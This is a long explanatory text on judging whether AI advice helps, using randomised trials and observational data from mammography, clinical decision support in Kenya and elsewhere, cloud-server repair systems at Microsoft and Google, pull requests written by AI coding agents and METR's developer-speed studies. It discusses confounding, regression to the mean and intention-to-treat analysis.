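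Other studies suggest that the effect depends heavily on how radiologists use the AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which an AI replaced one of the two radiologists and detection rose by only 4%. In a Korean study, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review combined these two with MASAI and got a ratio of 1.13 with an interval from 0.83 to 1.55, but advised against using the figure because the studies were designed to answer different questions. Because the effects vary this much, some of the agreement between PRAIM and MASAI may be luck.

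### Comparing results before and after the AI arrived

A before-and-after study avoids PRAIM's main problem because if every examination after a certain date is read with the AI, radiologists can't reserve it for the easy ones. Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues used this design in Denmark in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*. The study compared 60,751 women screened in the 13 months before the change with 58,246 screened in the 11 months after it, according to HealthDay's *AI cuts radiologists workload in mammography screening* (2024). *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and recalls fell by about 20%.

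The Danish study's rise in detection, about 17%, is close to PRAIM's, and the two studies have different weaknesses. An unrecorded reason for choosing the AI could bias PRAIM but not the Danish study. Other changes around the time the AI was introduced, such as new staff, new equipment or a difference in which women attended, could bias the Danish study. Its "before" period ran from October 2020 to November 2021, during the pandemic, when attendance may have been unusual.

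Adjustment can account for changes in the women being screened. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study that matched women screened with an AI to similar women from earlier years. The study found that cancer detection on ordinary mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000. However, matching on the women's features does not account for changes in staff or equipment.

A change in case mix can make a before-and-after comparison misleading. The small study *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* covers 24,373 mammogram readings from before an AI was introduced and 6,803 from afterwards. Screening made up 87% to 88% of mammograms in 2017 and 2018, but only about half from 2019 to 2021. The rest were diagnostic examinations, which doctors typically order because of a symptom or an earlier finding, and which reveal cancer more often. Comparing all the earlier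 years with 2021 would therefore credit the AI with detections that were due to the change in patients. Compared with 2019 and 2020, when the mix was similar, the overall detection rate was higher in 2021 but the rate among women aged 50 to 74 who came for screening was lower, so the result depends on which patients are counted. That age group had only four to seven invasive cancers a year, and neither difference is strong evidence about the AI's effect.

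## Randomised trials of AI advice

An evaluator can trust the comparisons so far only if they know why people used the AI in some cases and not in others. In a randomised trial, a computer makes that choice at random, as it did for the women in MASAI, so nobody's opinion of the case can influence it.

### What random assignment balances

In the invented table of 2,000 patients, half were severe, and the doctors' choices put 200 severe patients in one group and 800 in the other. If a computer had split the same patients at random, each group would have had about 500 severe patients, and 95% of such splits would have put between 478 and 522 in each. At the edge of that range, a useless AI would appear to change the death rate by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 15 when the doctors chose the groups. A random split would also have roughly balanced frailty, a doctor's private worry, and anything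 else that was already true of the patients, whether or not anyone recorded it.

Some imbalance remains by chance, but it shrinks as the trial grows, and the confidence interval allows for it. With 20,000 patients the 1.1 points would fall to about 0.35.

Randomisation balances the groups more reliably when it makes more separate assignments. If a coin flip decides which of two hospitals gets the AI, every difference between the hospitals stays in the comparison, however many patients they treat.

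### Choosing what to randomise

Randomising individual patients gives the most random assignments. In the trial reported in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), 15,965 hospital patients were randomly split into two groups. An AI read all their electrocardiograms but warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying in only one group. Within 90 days, 3.6% of that group had died, compared with 4.3% of the other. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the reduction was mainly among patients the AI classed as high-risk (hazard ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.90). This makes the result more convincing, because a warning could hardly have helped the others.

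The same 39 doctors treated both groups, which weakens this design. If the warnings taught a doctor to read every electrocardiogram more carefully, her control patients benefited too, and the trial understated the effect. Researchers can avoid this by randomising clinicians, although clinicians can still influence colleagues in the other group. Randomising whole wards or hospitals prevents more of this spillover but leaves fewer units to randomise. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial of CONCERN, a warning system that applies machine learning to nurses' notes. The trial randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, and 0.55% of patients died in units with the system, compared with 0.95% in the others. This 42% reduction is very large for a warning system, and with 74 units, some of it could come from chance differences between their patients.

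Researchers can also run the AI for everyone and randomise whether staff see its output. The control group then has a record of what the AI would have advised, as PRAIM's did.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model's advice in ordinary consultations. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. While the officer types, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red signal but can ignore the advice.

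*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, some of whom had an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

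Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, a largely different team, then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. Research assistants phoned patients three and 14 days after the visit without knowing which group each patient was in. The main outcome was treatment failure, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a need for unplanned care at a higher level, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Physicians judged each reported event without knowing the patient's group. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

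### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw odds ratio is (102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) = 1.08, which slightly favours working without the AI. The published odds ratio is 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), which favours the AI but is not statistically significant. It comes from a model with a separate baseline risk for each clinic and each clinician.

Random assignment left some clinics with many more patients in one group than in the other. Agweyu and colleagues don't mention balancing the two groups within each clinic, and each clinic had only about six of the officers. If a coin flip decided each officer's group, six officers would split evenly 31% of the time, and five to one or more unevenly 22% of the time. The Pipeline clinic had 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, and the Zimmerman clinic had 401 and 1,088. AI patients outnumbered control patients at eight of the 16 clinics, and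 those eight treated 70% of the AI group but only 32% of the control group.

If treatment fails more often at those eight clinics whether or not they use the AI, the raw comparison makes the AI look worse than it is. The table shows how this could produce the reversal. The patient numbers and total failures are real, but the split of failures between the clinics is invented.

| | AI patients | Failures | Control patients | Failures |
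|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight clinics with more AI patients | 3,291 | 88 (2.7%) | 1,511 | 52 (3.4%) |
| Eight clinics with more control patients | 1,402 | 14 (1.0%) | 3,143 | 42 (1.3%) |
| All clinics | 4,693 | 102 (2.2%) | 4,654 | 94 (2.0%) |

Here the AI reduces failures by about a quarter in both sets of clinics, yet the AI group has more failures overall. For this to happen, the failure rate without the AI must be about 2.6 times as high in one set as in the other. Clinics in different neighbourhoods might differ that much, but the article doesn't give the number of failures at each clinic.

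Differences between clinicians could also explain the reversal. If one busy officer in the AI group had many failures, they would all count against the AI in the raw figures, while the model would attribute some of them to that officer. The quirk of odds ratios described earlier can't explain the reversal, because the ratio crossed 1.

The adjusted figure is probably the better one, since the AI can't have affected which clinic a patient went to. But it depends on a model fitted to only 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic and two per clinician. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but this adds less support than it seems to, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. The Kawangware clinic, for example, had 24 control patients, so a 2% failure rate would mean about 0.5 expected failures among them.

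Another analysis, which also adjusted for age, diagnosis and other features, gave an odds ratio of 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). Officers in the AI group recorded the diagnosis with the AI's help, so a given diagnosis may not mean the same thing in both groups. Adjusting for diagnosis could therefore add bias, as it can when hospitals code their records differently.

Missing patients are a further problem. The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group, and the groups differed by only eight failures. They also left out 560 patients who saw more than one officer, in some cases for a follow-up review. Patients who need a review are more likely to be doing badly, so leaving them out may have removed failures. The researchers have promised to release anonymised data within a year of publication. If the data include the clinic and the officer, others could check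 the adjustment, but they still wouldn't know what happened to the patients who were lost.

### How many patients a rare outcome needs

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

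patients. For a fall from 2% to 1% this gives about 2,300.

The formula treats patients as independent, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how alike their results are. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies that ρ is 0.0056. This raises the required sample to about 3,500 patients per group, or 3,900 after allowing for 10% dropout. Their target of 9,000 patients in total was therefore enough to detect the effect they had in mind.

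Halving the failure rate is a lot to expect of a tool that comments on notes. A fall from 2.0% to 1.8% is more realistic, and detecting it would take about 73,000 patients per group by the formula, or 110,000 with the same design effect. At 90 patients per clinician, the trial would need about 2,400 clinicians. Running the original trial for longer would not have made it large enough. With ρ at 0.0056, one clinician's patients can never provide more information than 1/ρ, or about 178, independent patients, so 103 clinicians provide the equivalent of at most about 9,200 patients per group.

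An effect this small could still be worth having. The language model cost about 4 US cents per patient, so preventing one failure in every 500 patients would cost about $20 in model fees, although running the whole system costs more.

Hospital admission and death would be more objective outcomes, but only 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group were admitted or died. Simulations suggested that detecting modest changes in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

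### Judging the care instead of the outcome

The usual alternative is a process measure, which scores what the clinician did. Process measures need far fewer patients because errors are common. The figures from Korom and colleagues imply that physicians found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits conducted without the AI. The formula above gives about 1,100 patients per group to detect a 16% reduction in that rate, before allowing for clustering.

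In the Kenyan trial, physicians who didn't know which patients were in the AI group rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The table compares their ratings with measures that depend less on how well the notes were written. A ratio above 1 means the item was more common with the AI.

| Measure | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Experts rated the diagnosis appropriate | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Experts rated the treatment plan appropriate | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
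| Experts rated the notes comprehensive | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Incorrect prescription of malaria drugs | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Diagnosis of malnutrition in young children | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |

All three ratings improved by nearly the same amount, and none of the other measures clearly changed. Officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the notes, so the experts may partly have been grading GPT-4o's writing. But the other measures had too few patients to rule out a real improvement. The analysis of antibiotics for fever, for example, included only 315 patients.

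Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) relied less on notes in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after seeing a language model's comments. Clinic physicians examined and treated the same patients, then assessed both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests also checked for common conditions.

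Better care does not necessarily improve outcomes. In visits without the AI, the figures from Korom and colleagues imply treatment errors about 55% of the time, yet only 4.3% of patients said they were not feeling better. Most of these errors evidently made little difference to how patients felt soon afterwards. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up with little treatment, so better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly.

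Some benefits may also appear too late to count in the trial. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer called Njeri says AI Consult helped her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. In the trial, such a miss would have counted as a failure only if it came to light within 14 days.

Extra care can also harm patients or make no difference. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies of alerts for sudden kidney damage, with 41,837 patients. The alerts were associated with more specialist consultations, more dialysis and less worsening of the kidney damage, but not with fewer deaths. A process measure is a good substitute for patient outcomes when earlier trials have shown that the measured step helps similar patients. An expert's opinion that a plan looks appropriate is much weaker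 evidence.

### Comparing patients as assigned

Clinicians in the AI group don't always take the advice. Experts in the Kenyan trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of the cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The analysis should still include the cases in which they ignored it, even though the AI is unlikely to have helped there.

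An intention-to-treat comparison keeps every patient in the group to which the trial assigned them, whether or not anyone followed the advice. Dropping the patients whose doctors didn't follow it brings confounding back, because doctors don't choose at random which advice to follow. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 patients to doctors with a useless AI and 1,000 to doctors without it, and half of each group is severely ill. As in the earlier table, 5% of mild and 30% of severe patients die, and doctors follow the advice for 80% of mild patients and 20% of severe ones.

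| | Mild | Severe | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 500 | 500 | 175 | 17.5% |
| AI, all patients | 500 | 500 | 175 | 17.5% |
| AI, advice followed | 400 | 100 | 50 | 10% |
| AI, advice not followed | 100 | 400 | 125 | 25% |

The intention-to-treat comparison correctly shows no effect. Comparing the control group with only the patients whose doctors followed the advice would make the AI appear to save 7.5 lives per 100 patients.

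The 2026 study *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* has this problem throughout because it did not assign patients at random. Of 2,906 patients with an alert, the researchers put the 1,409 whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours in the "AI-guided" group and the rest in the "usual care" group. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second. As with TREWS, every patient had an alert, and the groups differed in how staff responded. Immortal time bias is also possible, since a patient whose heart stopped before staff responded would count as usual care. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* is the published protocol for VITAL-MD, a randomised trial of this kind of alert.

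An intention-to-treat comparison measures the effect of having the AI available, which is smaller than the effect of following its advice. Researchers can estimate the second effect by using random assignment as an instrument. If half of the AI group got a drug the AI recommended, nobody in the control group did, and the death rate was 2 percentage points lower in the AI group, then the drug lowered the death rate by 2 / 0.5 = 4 points among those who got it. The calculation assumes that the AI affected deaths only through that drug. This is doubtful for a tool like AI Consult, which comments on everything from the patient's history to the prescription.

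### SCREEN, a trial of hidden and displayed alerts

The SCREEN trial (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*) tested sepsis alerts on 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals. The alert used a fixed rule instead of machine learning, and fired when a patient had at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours, based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. The trial had a stepped-wedge design. The researchers began with the alerts hidden on every ward, then made them visible on five more wards about every two months, in random order.

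In the unadjusted results, as reported in an appraisal by Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of 29,442 patients on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of 30,613 on wards with hidden alerts. After adjustment the relative risk was 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93), so the reported reduction in deaths depends entirely on the adjustment. Sensible Medicine, a medical commentary site, complained that the article's conclusion left out the raw difference.

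The design makes adjustment necessary because hidden alerts were most common early in the trial and visible ones late, so anything that changed over time also differed between the groups. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and 11.8% of patients in the visible group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the hidden group. More patients in the visible group also had weakened immune systems. The raw comparison was therefore probably biased against the alerts. The adjusted comparison in effect compares wards with visible and hidden alerts during the same months, which works if the pandemic affected both sets of wards similarly. That is uncertain, because hospitals set aside some wards for COVID-19 patients. The visible group may also not have been sicker in every way, since the alert fired for 14.6% of its patients, compared with 17.6% of the hidden group.

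Because the software also recorded hidden alerts, the researchers could compare the care patients received after visible and hidden alerts. Within 12 hours, 14.4% of patients with a visible alert had intravenous fluids, compared with 6.8% of those with a hidden one. Staff also tested lactate more often when alerts were visible. These changes make a benefit plausible, but the adjusted results also include possible harms. New dialysis or similar kidney support (odds ratio 1.20) and emergency calls for cardiac arrest (1.24) were more common with visible alerts. These figures are also unreliable if the adjustment did not fully remove the effects of the pandemic.

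Earlier trials of sepsis alerts had been small. Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, pooled seven of them, with a total of 3,409 sepsis patients, and found an odds ratio for death of 0.84 (0.60 to 1.18). Their search ended before SCREEN appeared. The estimate is close to SCREEN's, but the interval includes considerable harm. In the four trials that reported the timing, patients with alerts got antibiotics only five minutes sooner on average, so earlier antibiotics are unlikely to explain a 16% reduction in the odds of death.

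Analysing only patients with sepsis can also undo some of the randomisation. If an alert leads doctors to diagnose sepsis in milder cases, the alert group will include more patients who would have survived anyway. SCREEN avoided this by counting deaths among everyone admitted to the wards.

### Other trials with patient outcomes

Few studies of AI advice measure what happens to patients. A 2026 review, *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, found that only five of 11 studies reported patient outcomes.

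The largest benefit reported in a 2026 trial was for stroke. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports on GOLDEN BRIDGE II, which randomised 77 Chinese hospitals with 21,603 patients. In one group of hospitals, software analysed brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatment. Over three months, 2.9% of patients in those hospitals had another stroke or a heart attack, or died of vascular causes, compared with 3.9% in the others (hazard ratio 0.74, 0.58 to 0.93). Overall deaths and disability did not differ significantly.

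The process measures improved little for such a large effect. Hospitals with the software delivered 91.4% of the recommended items of care, compared with 89.8% in the others. At about 7.6 items per patient, that is one additional item for every eight patients. The software group had about one fewer vascular event for every 95 patients, so if the extra items were responsible, every 12 of them prevented one event, which few treatments could match in three months. The software may have helped in ways the measures missed, such as identifying the cause of the stroke more accurately, or the hospitals may have differed in other ways. BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care* reports the researchers' warning that differences in care patterns and later outpatient care might have affected the results. Doctors in the software group were also trained to use it,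 so the trial tested the software and training together.

HealthDay's *Clinical Decision Support System Does Not Improve CKD Outcomes* (2026) describes a trial of software for chronic kidney disease in 30 Chinese primary care centres. All the centres had lessons from kidney specialists, and half, chosen at random, also had the software. Over six months the share of patients with a diagnosis on record rose by 21.4 percentage points in the centres with the software and by 27.9 points in those without it. In a before-and-after study, the rise in the centres with the software would have looked like an effect of the software.

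Alerts for sudden kidney damage also looked better in non-randomised studies than in randomised trials. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten earlier non-randomised studies, seven of which reported better patient outcomes. Three randomised trials suggested less benefit, and in one of them, more patients at non-teaching hospitals died with the alerts than without them.

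## Repair recommendations for machines and software

Randomised trials of AI advice are often easier to run on machines than on patients. A company with thousands of servers of the same model can have a computer pick at random which ones get the AI's repair, then see which ones fail. But most repair records come from ordinary work in which people chose the repairs, so they raise the same difficulties as hospital records.

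### What case mix means for repairs

Machines differ in age, in how hard their owners run them, and in what has gone wrong. In the maintenance contracts that Vanderschueren and colleagues studied, the machines were up to 39 years old at the start and ran for 300 to 8,500 hours a year. If one repair was used mainly on old machines that run day and night, its failure rate can't fairly be compared with another repair's.

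Machines that look similar on paper can also fail at very different rates. *Understanding Deterioration Random Effects for Causal Discovery in Infrastructure Management* (2026) estimated that the failure rates of individual pumps ranged from 0.004 to 622 times the baseline rate. Even if the true range is much narrower, a few pumps that fail often could determine the result of a comparison if they are all in one group.

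A repairer's success rate also depends on how jobs are assigned. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs the machines in its data centres. Software recommends what technicians should try, and after a certain number of failed attempts the case goes to expert technicians. The experts therefore get the machines that ordinary repairs couldn't fix, and their success rate could look poor however good they are. An AI that mechanics consult only about baffling faults would have the same problem.

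### Machines that improve without a working repair

People often repair a machine because a reading was unusually bad. Part of a bad reading is usually a temporary fluctuation, so the next reading tends to be better even if the repair does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose a factory has 1,000 pumps. Half are in good condition and vibrate at 4 mm per second on average, and half are worn and vibrate at 6. On any day, half of the pumps in each condition read exactly their average, a quarter read 2 too high and a quarter read 2 too low. An AI recommends a repair that has no effect for every pump that reads 6 or more. These are 375 worn pumps and 125 good ones.

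| | Pumps | Average first reading | Average next reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 500 | 6.5 | 5.5 | −1.0 |
| Not repaired | 500 | 3.5 | 4.5 | +1.0 |

The repaired pumps seem to improve and the others seem to get worse. An evaluator who compares the changes would credit the useless repair with a reduction of 2.0. An evaluator who compares only the later readings would find the repaired pumps 1.0 worse than the rest and might conclude that the repair damaged them. That difference is due to confounding by indication.

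One remedy is to take a second reading before the repair and measure the change from there. In this example, the flagged pumps would average 5.5 on the second reading and 5.5 again after the repair. This works only if the fluctuation has passed by the second reading. A more reliable remedy is to leave a random half of the flagged pumps unrepaired for comparison. Their readings would also fall to 5.5, so the drop could not be credited to the repair.

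### Parts replaced before they fail

An AI that predicts failures will often recommend replacing a part that still works. Once a technician removes the part, nobody can see how long it would have lasted.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 parts would fail within a month. One AI flags 100 parts, including 80 that would fail. Another flags 100 parts at random, including about ten that would fail. Technicians replace every flagged part, and the new parts all last the month, so both AIs have a perfect record on the parts they flagged. Their results differ only among the other 900 parts, where 20 fail with the first AI and about 90 with the second. To interpret those numbers, an evaluator has to know that about 100 parts would have failed without replacements, and has to get that figure from other machines or earlier months, which may have had a different mix of cases.

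Inspecting replaced parts helps, but a cracked part might have run for another year. Statisticians call such lifetimes censored, because the record shows only that the part lasted at least until its removal. *A Structural Causal Model for Electronic Device Reliability* (2025) deals with such data. The usual methods for censored data assume that, among parts with the same recorded features, removal was unrelated to how soon the part would have failed. An AI that is good at spotting failing parts breaks that assumption unless the analyst has the information the AI used.

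Public test data can lack any record of maintenance. For example, NASA's C-MAPSS collection, a standard benchmark, only follows unmaintained aircraft engines until they fail. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) used it to plan overhauls, so it had to assume how much an overhaul helps.

Vanderschueren and colleagues had real contracts, but with only one maintenance frequency per machine, so they tested their method on breakdowns simulated from the real machines' features. The schedules chosen by their adjusted method cost 7% more than the best possible ones, compared with 11% more without adjustment and 24% more with a single frequency for all machines. The test was favourable because the simulated breakdowns depended only on recorded features and chance, which ruled out hidden confounding. For real data, they suggest asking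 the people who planned the past maintenance whether the records include everything that influenced their decisions.

### Narya, a live experiment on cloud servers

Microsoft avoided the early-replacement problem by leaving some suspect machines alone. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system that predicted which servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud would soon fail and chose what to do about them. It began running in June 2019. Azure rents out virtual machines, several of which share one physical server.

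Before Narya, every suspect server went through the same fixed steps: new virtual machines were blocked, existing ones were moved elsewhere if possible, and after seven days the rest were moved by force and the server was sent for repair. Levy and colleagues point out that under this rule they could not know what a different action would have achieved.

Narya instead ran a separate experiment for each type of predicted failure and assigned servers at random to different actions. Some experiments included a group of servers that Narya left alone. If Narya flagged a server again during an experiment, the server got the same action as before. The outcome was the number of virtual machine interruptions, including those on servers that received the virtual machines Narya moved, so an action couldn't appear better by moving interruptions to other servers. Narya counted interruptions from the time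 of its decision, even if the action came days later. Counting from the action would have favoured slow actions by ignoring interruptions during the wait, much as immortal time bias favours treatments that start late.

Microsoft ran one experiment on servers with a disk controller error. In past records, 85% of servers with this error and no other warning had failed within seven days, so moving their virtual machines away looked like an obvious improvement over doing nothing. At first, the experiment showed no significant benefit from moving them. Many servers failed too soon for the move to work, or their disks were already too damaged. After more than four months the difference became significant, with about 28% fewer interruptions from this fault. Microsoft then tried a soft reboot, which restarts the server's operating system while preserving the virtual machines, but it failed on all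 51 servers that attempted it.

Another experiment showed that a standard repair was unnecessary. For one storage error, Microsoft had been sending servers for diagnosis after the waiting period. Returning them to service instead prevented about half of the interruptions associated with that error.

Across all the experiments in March 2020, Levy and colleagues estimated that Narya reduced interruptions from the hardware faults it targeted by 26% compared with the fixed rule. Always choosing the best action would have reduced them by 35%. To estimate how the fixed rule would have performed across all the servers, they scaled up the results from the servers that got its action, which is reasonable because those servers were selected at random.

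Narya could also use a "bandit" algorithm, which gradually gives more servers the action that is doing best but keeps trying the others. This helps when the best action changes. For one disk fault, doing nothing looked slightly better starting in January 2020, but by late March blocking new virtual machines and moving the existing ones was consistently better. Narya recorded the probability with which it chose each action. Evaluators who use importance sampling to score a different policy on these records therefore don't have to estimate those probabilities, whereas evaluators of the AI Clinician did.

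### Later systems at Microsoft and Google

Azure's current system, AFPD, has run since 2024 and still uses randomised experiments and bandits. In the blog post *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues report that it cut reboots by a further 36% or more, but they don't describe the comparison behind that figure.

Microsoft has also tested a repair policy learned from ordinary records. In *Deoxys*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) trained software on 20,218 incidents in which a server had stopped responding. The choice was between rebooting the server and moving its virtual machines to another one. Confounding is less worrying here than in most hospital data, because an automatic rule had made the past decisions, without human judgment, from diagnostic signals that Microsoft had on record.

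Microsoft then ran a randomised test from February to June 2023. Servers in 23 regions followed either Deoxys or the old rule, with 802 incidents under Deoxys and 845 under the old rule. Average downtime was 53% lower with Deoxys, and interruptions were 49.5% less frequent.

Much of that gain may not have required an AI to choose for each server. Microsoft always moved the virtual machines in a small random group of servers, and Deoxys had only 24% less downtime than this group. If Deoxys had 47% of the old rule's downtime and 76% of this group's, then always moving had 47 / 76 = 62% of the old rule's downtime, a 38% reduction. Microsoft didn't adopt this policy because always moving needs too many spare servers.

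Always moving virtual machines worked well in the small group, which is hard to reconcile with the estimates from old records. According to the model, the old rule's mistakes were usually to move machines that a reboot would have restored sooner. However, the small group had only 106 incidents.

Google's HardwareDx, which Wen and colleagues described in November 2026, recommends physical repairs to the machines that train and run AI models. Each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts. The software uses the results of a long series of tests to predict which parts are faulty. A technician reseats or replaces them, and the machine repeats the tests until it passes.

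Google randomly assigned individual machines to HardwareDx or to a system of hand-written rules that engineers had maintained for years. Average repair time was 18.3% shorter with HardwareDx on machines with Nvidia's H100 chips and 16.1% shorter on machines with one of Google's own chips. The standard errors imply 95% intervals of about 3% to 33% for the H100 machines (225 repairs) and 11% to 21% for the machines with Google's chip (2,567 repairs). Repair time is measured until a machine passes its tests and returns to work, so a quick repair would still count as quick if the machine broke down again a week later. Microsoft's count of interruptions is a better guide to whether a repair lasted.

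### Ranking AI agents by accepted code changes

A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, which the project's maintainers can merge into the code or reject. The AIDev dataset collects pull requests that AI agents wrote on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 of them from five agents. These pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the results don't describe current agents, but they show how the mix of cases affects a ranking.

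| Agent | Pull requests | Accepted, whole period | Accepted, same 11 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 2,002 | 77.9% | 79.9% |
| Cursor | 569 | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| Claude Code | 139 | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,194 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Devin | 2,252 | 61.6% | 68.0% |

Maintainers accepted 82.1% of changes to documentation but only 66.1% of new features, so an agent that mostly wrote documentation could look better than one that did harder work. When Pinna and colleagues compared agents within each type of task, their ranking sometimes changed. Claude Code had the highest acceptance rate for documentation and new features. Devin had the lowest rate overall but did better than Codex on tests, 64.7% to 59.6%.

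These reversals may be due to chance. Claude Code's lead in documentation is based on about 13 pull requests. Of 64 comparisons between two agents on the same type of task, only six were statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and all six matched the overall ranking. Five were on bug fixes, where maintainers accepted 83.0% of Codex's changes and 45.6% of Devin's.

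The mix of tasks could not have mattered much. Documentation made up between 8.6% and 16.9% of each agent's work, and a difference of that size would change an agent's overall acceptance rate by only about 1.3 percentage points, whereas Codex led Devin by 16. Timing mattered more, because Devin's records began months before Codex's and Devin's acceptance rate rose later. In the 11 weeks when all five agents were active, Codex's lead over Devin shrank to 12 points and Devin tied with Copilot.

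The ranking also depends on which pull requests an analyst includes. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) put Copilot last among the same five agents, with an average acceptance rate of 45%. Pinna and colleagues kept only pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, which may explain part of the difference. They also left out pull requests that were still open, as did *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026). If an agent's weakest changes tend to get no response, leaving them out makes the agent look better.

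Maintainers differ too. *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that acceptance varied clearly between task types in Android projects but hardly at all in iOS projects. Comparing agents on the same type of task doesn't remove differences between the projects they worked on.

### Why an accepted change may not be a working repair

A merged pull request shows that a maintainer approved the change, which is closer to expert opinion than to an outcome. Pinna and colleagues acknowledge that merged changes may contain bugs. They also cite a study by He and colleagues of projects that adopted Cursor. Those projects sped up for about two months and then returned to their earlier pace, but the added complexity and the warnings from code-checking tools persisted.

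A pull request can be rejected even if its code works. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study in which Ehsani and colleagues sorted rejected pull requests by hand. Most were rejected because reviewers had abandoned them, they duplicated other pull requests, or the program failed to build or pass its tests. Only the last reason is evidence about whether the change worked. To judge a bug fix by its outcome, an evaluator would have to check whether the bug came back, whether the fix broke something else, and whether anyone later had to undo it.

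### METR's experiments with software developers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measured a different outcome, how long developers take to finish a task. Fortune reports that METR's first study recruited 16 experienced developers, who expected AI to make them faster. They listed tasks in their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

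METR started a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that ten developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and that new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). But METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One participant said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

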